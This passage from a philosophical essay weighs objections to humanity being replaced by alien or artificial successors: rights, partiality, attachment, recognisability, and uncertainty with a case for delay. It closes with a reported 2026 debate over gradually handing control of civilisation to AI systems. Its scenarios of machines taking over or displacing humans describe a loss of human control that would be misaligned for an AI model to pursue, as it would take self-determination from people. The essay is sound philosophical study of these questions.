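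The founders could limit where the steps may lead, for instance by ruling out any future without private thought. This would protect them from the outcome they fear, but they would have to give up the claim that content may change without limit. Their descendants might also have good reasons to want the limit removed.

### When the rules for changing values change

Judging whether a way of changing someone's values is fair also depends on values. Suppose a society bans persuasion by machines that know each listener's weaknesses. After a fair debate, people decide that such machines are just good teachers, and they lift the ban. From then on, they accept as legitimate the changes in values that they would once have blamed on manipulation. Several generations later, people might come to see the chance to object as a nuisance and drop that too.

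When a new rule, R_1, is proposed to replace the original, R_0, someone has to decide which rule to use to judge the replacement. Using the rule in force at the time means that people use R_0 to approve R_1, then R_1 to approve R_2, and so on, until they live under a rule that R_0 would have ruled out. The problem of gradual change then applies to the rules themselves. Using R_0 forever avoids this but locks in one generation's idea of fairness, including its mistakes. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar difficulty, because someone must choose its method in advance.

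People improve their methods by using the methods they already have. Doctors came to prefer trials in which patients don't know which treatment they are getting, because evidence they already accepted showed that expectations could distort results. Similarly, a society could realize that its debates exclude people who can't read, judge this unfair by its present standards, and change how it holds debates. But patients recover or die whatever doctors believe about evidence. Unless moral realism is true, nothing similar will show a society that its new rules of persuasion are worse.

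A compromise would let people revise any rule as long as they could still discover that the revision was a mistake and reverse it. The society with the persuasive machines could then try the machines for a while, provided some people stayed out of their reach and could report on what happened to the rest. This leaves much more open than fixing R_0 would, but it still fixes something, because a generation that used the rules to abolish criticism permanently would be acting illegitimately, however well it had argued.

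So the procedural view allows what people value to change, but requires the way they revise their values to stay stable. The galaxy-beings could lose every pleasure and institution we know and still satisfy it, as long as they kept caring whether they had good reasons and whether anyone objected. Caring about those things is itself a thin conception of the good, and many possible beings wouldn't share it. The contented species that basks in warm shallows might never examine its values. If its ancestors had reasoned their way to that life, it could satisfy someone who values honest inquiry only as a route to better values, but not someone who also wants mistakes to remain correctable, because the creatures would never look for any.

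## Objections to accepting alien successors

Suppose that humanity's successors were going to be happy beings that basked in warm shallows and perhaps never questioned how they lived. Even if everyone agreed that their lives would be good, a person could still object to how they took over, to the end of the human line, or to the loss of particular things that humans love. She could also ask how anyone had found out in advance that the new lives would be good.

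### The alien fleet

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander imagines that scientists detect a huge alien fleet on its way to Earth. They translate some of its messages and learn that the crew intend to kill every human and take the planet's resources. The aliens have far better technology than we do, and presumably they are conscious individuals with hopes of their own. A trick from science fiction, such as a microbe or a computer virus, might still stop them. Alexander bets that even people who welcome digital successors would want humanity to use it.

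He doubts that this is prejudice, because it would be very odd to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more here than any comparison between the two civilisations.

Someone who ranks futures only by total welfare may have to accept an invasion in which alien settlers replace humanity. If 8 billion humans have lives worth 1 unit each, and 80 billion settlers would have lives worth 2, the invasion raises the total from 8 billion units to 160 billion. She could say that rights are useful rules that should give way when this much welfare is at stake. But if the strong could clear out the weak whenever they expected to live better, every powerful group would be tempted to make that prediction about itself. So even a utilitarian has a reason to want a firmer rule. Because that reason depends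 on consequences, it might fail if nobody doubted that the settlers would live better, but someone who values rights for their own sake would still oppose the invasion.

Alexander adds that aliens who want to kill humanity can't be as superior as they think. This is plausible as a claim about their morals, but humans would have a right to resist even if it were false. A patient may fight off a surgeon who wants to take her organs to save five dying people, even if he is otherwise wiser and kinder than she is.

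The objection applies to replacement by force. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept artificial successors if they didn't want to replace us by force. If people freely had fewer children and the last of them died of old age, as in Shiller's proposal, no one's rights would be violated, because people who are never conceived have no right to be born.

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose settlers buy land at prices every seller gladly accepts, and after a century they own nearly all of it. The sellers' grandchildren have nowhere to farm, though no one has stolen anything. People who think property rights are absolute will see no wrong in this, while those who think everyone is entitled to a place to live will say the settlers have pushed the grandchildren out.

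Rights also protect the successors. If peaceful alien beings already live among us and have rights like ours, humans may not exterminate them to keep the planet for themselves. A human fleet on its way to clear an inhabited world would deserve the same resistance as the fleet Alexander describes.

### Preferring one's own kind

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Hanson makes a similar charge of prejudice against people who fear artificial descendants more than human ones. Some opponents of successionism answer by comparing humanity to a family:

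1. A person may prefer her own family to strangers who are smarter, kinder and happier.
2. To justify this, she doesn't have to show that her relatives are worth more than the strangers.
3. Her preference for humans over other possible successors is of the same kind.
4. So she may refuse to have humanity replaced by better beings, without claiming that humans are the best there could be.

This argument relies on an attachment people already have. No one would agree to sterilise her sisters so that more admirable women could take their place. The argument doesn't define value so that only biological humans count, which would be hard to defend.

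One reply is that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and they rightly try to control it. That a preference is natural doesn't show that anyone should act on it. Someone who favors humans can say that, on reflection, she endorses her love for her family but not her urge for revenge. She would then have to ask whether she also endorses her preference for humans, especially if it conflicts with a wish to see more happiness and more kinds of mind in the world.

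A more serious reply is that racists also say they prefer their own kind. Whether such a preference is wrong depends largely on what it leads people to do. A mother may spend her savings on her own child's education, but she may not harm another child to win hers a scholarship. Racism is wrong partly because it denies people things they are owed. A couple who decide to have a child instead of building an artificial mind have not taken anything from that mind, because it never existed.

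This defence is sound, but it applies equally to humans who don't exist yet. If machines lose nothing by never existing, neither do our great-grandchildren. The preference for a human future is therefore a wish that living people have about what comes after them, and it can't rest on a duty to bring those great-grandchildren into existence.

The comparison with a family is also weaker over long periods. Love between relatives usually grows out of a shared life, but our only connection to people born 10,000 years from now is ancestry. Suppose our biological descendants came to torture children as a form of art, and went to war with an unrelated species whose members looked after one another and continued our research. Few people would want our descendants to win just because they shared our DNA.

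This suggests that preference for one's own kind has a limited weight. Let h and a be the worth of a human and an alien future by an impartial standard, and let k be the extra weight someone gives to humans. She prefers the human future when

$$k\,h > a$$

If she gives human futures twice the weight of alien ones (k = 2), she will choose a human future worth 6 over an alien one worth 10, but not over one worth 13. Only an unlimited k would rule out every alien future, and someone with an unlimited k would have to side with the torturers.

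People who argue this way often accept a great deal of change. They contrast two ways chimpanzees could have lost their place. In one, the chimpanzees slowly evolve into something like humans, with each generation descending from the last. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llama case combines an objection from partiality with an objection from rights, because sterilising creatures without their consent violates their rights. A test of partiality alone would need chimpanzees who choose to stop breeding.

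Someone can be partial to her own line of descent and still accept successors with alien values. One opponent of successionism, for example, would perhaps accept even a very fast computer simulation in which her family's descendants evolved and then repopulated the Earth. She would require that everyone in the simulation be real and live a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not just as a way of getting grandchildren. After enough generations, those descendants could have values as strange as any machine's, and her partiality would not rule them out.

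Some people hope to continue the human line gradually, by merging with machines. Alexander doubts this will happen by default. He notes that surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. If merged minds fell behind in the same way, they would last only while something protected them from competition.

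Partiality toward their own kind gives living people a fair reason to decline replacement by alien successors if they could prevent it without wronging anyone. It doesn't show that the alien future would be worse. The successors could prefer their own kind with the same justification.

### Wanting others to carry on

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks people care about future generations largely because they want the things they love to last. Cholbi (2015) sets out and criticises this view in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*. Scheffler calls the survival of humanity after one's own death the "collective afterlife", and predicts that people who lost confidence in it would see less point in much of what they now do. If others will carry on our values, he writes, the future is more like "a party one had to leave early" than a room full of people one has never met.

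Scheffler says that valuing something usually involves being attached to it, and that people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with. Someone who loves a rug her family has owned for generations can't love a rug that hasn't been woven yet in the same way, even if she expects it to be beautiful. Concern for the future therefore starts from existing people, practices and things, and alien successors might keep none of these even if their lives were wonderful.

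Scheffler draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we should regret the loss of a valuable thing even when something better replaces it. Suppose a museum can either add a painting worth 5 units to its collection, or add one worth 10 and destroy an old one worth 5. Someone who wants only to maximise value is indifferent, because the gain is 5 in both cases. Cohen would have a reason to choose the first option, because it preserves the old painting. If humanity is like that painting, there is a reason to preserve it even when its successors would be twice as good.

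This attitude leaves room for change. Scheffler thinks that people who want to preserve human life also want to preserve its inventiveness, which produces new ways of living and new kinds of value. He also accepts that other reasons can outweigh attachment. On Cholbi's account, Scheffler's hope may also be satisfied if later people hold values that merely grew out of ours.

Cholbi doubts that valuing something always involves wanting to preserve it. A person can value childhood without wanting to remain a child forever. A supporter of alien successors could say that humanity, too, is a valuable stage that need not last. Cholbi also argues that people don't need Scheffler's outlook to hope that humanity survives. Someone who cares only about good experiences and the best overall outcome also has a reason to hope for this, because more time allows more good lives. That person would be just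 as satisfied with aliens whose lives were equally good.

He also finds it oddly self-centred to want later generations to complete one's own story. Some people don't see their lives as stories, and they can still be glad that others will live good lives after them. This criticism is fair to someone who wants posterity to remember her, but less fair to a violin maker who wants people to go on playing music and doesn't care whether they know her name.

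Scheffler's prediction concerns a world in which humanity ends and nobody replaces it. If good successors are coming, the effect depends on what a person works at and what the successors care about. An astronomer who maps distant galaxies could expect curious machines to finish the map. A doctor looking for a cure for childhood leukaemia would have no later patients, because machines can't get the disease. A violin maker would need to know whether the successors liked music. If the successors only basked in warm water, none of the three could expect anyone to continue their work.

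Attachment to particular things, such as violin playing, is a reason to preserve them, and its strength varies from person to person. It is not evidence that a world without violins would be bad for beings who never wanted them. It is also compatible with alien successors having most of the universe, as long as someone still plays the violin.

### Recognising the future as human

In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the essay that sets out the Shakespeare test, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the stronger claim that we should give moral worth to the future only if we can recognise it as human. He treats this as a basic principle that doesn't follow from any other goal, and he supports it in two ways.

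Hoel argues that our ethics stops applying as beings become less like us. The death of one individual might matter less than a sneeze to a mind that spans a planet. A digital mind that can copy itself without limit might not care if someone destroyed one of the copies. Hoel concludes that we have nothing interesting to say about societies of such beings, and compares asking moral questions about them to applying human ethics to lions.

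We can't conclude that inhuman futures would lack value just because we are unable to judge them. A reader who knows no Chinese can't tell whether a Chinese poem is good, but her ignorance doesn't make it a bad poem. And if we couldn't judge inhuman futures at all, we couldn't say that they were worse than human ones or that anyone should prevent them.

The example of the copied mind also shows that our ethics can still be useful. Killing a person is wrong largely because it takes away the rest of her life. If an identical copy carries on with the same memories and plans, much of that loss may not occur, so destroying one copy may be a lesser wrong. This argument applies ordinary moral reasoning to an unfamiliar fact, and it is meaningful even though it may be difficult to work out.

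Hoel himself has a good deal to say about inhuman futures. He fears that parents who edit their children's genes will choose traits that help the child and neglect traits that help others. To explain this, he uses a rule from evolutionary biology, on which a gene for altruism spreads when

$$r b + B_e > c$$

Here c is what the altruist gives up, b is the benefit to relatives, r is how closely related they are, and B_e is the benefit to the wider group. Parents who design their own offspring will see little reason to make them sacrifice for the wider group. Hoel expects the result to be gifted people who despise everyone else.

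Hoel also worries about brain links that could merge many people into one mind. When surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient can behave as if they had two streams of consciousness. He infers that joining two brains closely enough might turn two streams into one, so linking all of humanity could resemble the murder of billions. In a third future, intelligent machines that feel nothing replace every conscious being.

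Hoel condemns these futures because they contain cruelty, destroy individual people or lack consciousness. These familiar objections don't apply to every alien future. We are supposing that the successors have good lives, which already excludes machines without feelings. A society of kind, separate, conscious beings could fail the Shakespeare test without having any of these faults.

Hoel also argues that being human is valuable in itself. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, drugs keep everyone happy, but Hoel thinks the society is still a dystopia because its people are denied human relationships. He also describes the people of Pompeii who died holding hands and sheltering their children, and he wants to preserve our connection to them.

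The rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* deprive people of deep relationships they could have had, whereas beings who were never capable of human friendship haven't lost it in the same way. Pompeii shows how strongly we respond when we recognise ourselves in other people. But people also sympathise more with a suffering ape than with a suffering octopus, and that difference doesn't reduce the octopus's pain.

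Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective term. A person may still want a recognisable future because she is attached to human ways of living, which is Scheffler's reason. Recognisability is also useful as evidence, because we can judge lives like our own more reliably than very strange ones. The less we recognise in future lives, the less confident we should be that they are good.

### Deciding before anyone can know

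The philosopher David Roden focuses on this uncertainty. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), he argued that it creates an impasse for transhumanism, the movement that favours improving humans through technology. *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) develops the problem and proposes a way out.

He starts with what he calls the Wide Human, a network of people and the languages, cities, tame animals, machines and even toothbrushes that depend on them. A posthuman, in his sense, is a descendant of this network that has become able to function and reproduce outside it through technical change, or a later descendant of such a being. The definition covers both machines and altered people, and doesn't require them to be more intelligent, better or happier than we are.

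People whose technology might produce posthumans can respond in two ways. They can try to judge in advance whether creating them would be good, which Roden calls accounting, or they can consider only the effects on humans and their modestly improved relatives, which he calls discounting. Accounting may be impossible, because some posthumans might have no sense of a self whose life could go well or badly. Discounting is irresponsible, because our own actions would cause the results, which could be wonderful or catastrophic. Roden calls this dilemma the posthuman impasse.

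He illustrates the difficulty with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious person to keep up and break up inhabited planets for materials. As the novelist, Stross can decide that this future is dreadful, but someone who met real posthumans would have to work out whether their lives were bad or only strange.

Roden thinks nobody can predict what posthumans will be like before they exist, but people could come to understand them afterwards by studying them, perhaps with help from beings who could think in both human and posthuman ways. He concludes that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we have an interest in making them or becoming them.

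An obvious objection is that people should take precautions against a change that could go terribly wrong. Roden answers that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost any decision, including giving up technology. A milder rule would require some evidence of danger before restricting a technology, but that evidence may not appear until the technology is nearly ready. In the nineteenth century, no one could have foreseen that the logic of George Boole and Gottlob Frege would help make computer programming possible.

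A review of Roden's later book, *Posthuman Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this convincing. The reviewer compares it to crossing a bridge and noticing only from the far side. On this view, the only sure precaution would be to stop all technological progress, which the reviewer considers unrealistic and probably undesirable.

Roden may be right about precaution, but he reaches his positive conclusion too quickly. Villagers who want to know whether a new mushroom is safe have an interest in seeing someone eat it, but no reason to serve it to the whole village at one meal. Similarly, an interest in learning about posthumans could justify creating a few of them under close observation, but not replacing humanity to find out. Even a small trial would carry a risk that the mushroom test doesn't, because posthumans by definition can reproduce without us.

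There is also a case for delay that doesn't assume human values are better. Suppose that a human future is certain to be worth 5, and that an alien future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Each is worth 5 on average, so someone who has to choose today has no reason to prefer either. If people can wait and find out what the alien future would be like, they will choose it when it is worth 10 and keep the human future otherwise. The average is then

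$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 5 = 7.5$$

Waiting gains 2.5 units because humans can hand over the world later, while successors who have replaced humanity may be unable or unwilling to bring humanity back. Wei Dai's advice that humans keep power for now relies on the same asymmetry. The reasoning also counts against permanently banning successors, since a ban would give up the chance of getting 10 units.

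Delay could lead to preventable deaths, since about 60 million people die every year and advanced machines might find treatments that would save some of them. Enforcing a delay might take surveillance and coercion, and humanity could destroy itself in the meantime. If waiting has a chance ℓ of revealing the truth and loses c units of value, it is worthwhile when 2.5ℓ is greater than c. On a linear view of value, the loss of resources matters little. By common estimates, only a few of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies move out of reach each year, so a century's delay would lose far less than a millionth of them.

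It is harder to say how large ℓ is. If Roden is right that people can learn about posthumans only by meeting them, ℓ may be close to zero for a society that just waits. A delay is useful only if people use it to learn, for example by studying consciousness or by living alongside a few artificial minds that couldn't take over. Alexander thinks making successors we could be proud of requires the same work as being able to trust them with decisions about humanity's fate.

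### Which objections depend on values

Three imagined handovers, all to machines with good lives, can separate the objections that depend on the successors' values from those that don't.

| Objection | Machines with alien values kill us and take over | Humans choose to die out, and machines with alien values follow | Humans choose to die out, and machines with human values follow |
|---|---|---|---|
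| Rights | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Partiality | Applies | Applies | Applies, if "our kind" means our biological line |
| Attachment | Applies | Applies to whatever the machines drop | Mostly does not apply |
| Recognisability | Applies | Applies | Mostly does not apply |
| Uncertainty | Applies | Applies | Applies less |

The last two columns differ only in the machines' values. The objection from rights has the same result in both, so it doesn't require successors to share our conception of the good. They could respect our rights because they feared punishment, or because we had nothing they wanted. Partiality based on ancestry doesn't require shared values either. The objections from attachment and recognisability do require them, at least in part, because they concern the survival of things we care about or understand.

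We can resolve uncertainty about whether the machines' lives are good even if they don't share our values, although familiar values would make this easier. But if the values of the people who wait drifted during a long delay until their choice was no better, by our standard, than a coin toss, the expected value of waiting would fall from 7.5 back to 5, however much they had learned about the machines. The argument for delay therefore works even if human and alien values count equally, but only if people's own standard stays fairly stable while they investigate.

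### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies argued about a handover that could leave humans alive and comfortable. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself in a lecture at Harvard, attacked what he calls the "silent consensus" that humans will almost inevitably lose their leading role in world affairs. This could happen without a rebellion, because competition would push companies to remove any human manager who slowed them down. Ball objects even if the machines turn out to be kind, because he thinks people's standing comes from the civilisation they built and their right to choose their own path, not from being the cleverest. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer, uses the word "handoverism" for plans to let AI systems take charge. He thinks most AI companies know that such plans are unwelcome but have nothing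 better, and he considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent machines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denied wanting AI to govern and said that nobody should give up self-determination for efficiency. Losing control in this way is different from losing what is valuable. People might live very well under machines that shared their values but have no say in where civilisation was going, or they might keep every decision to themselves and still create a future with little worth having.
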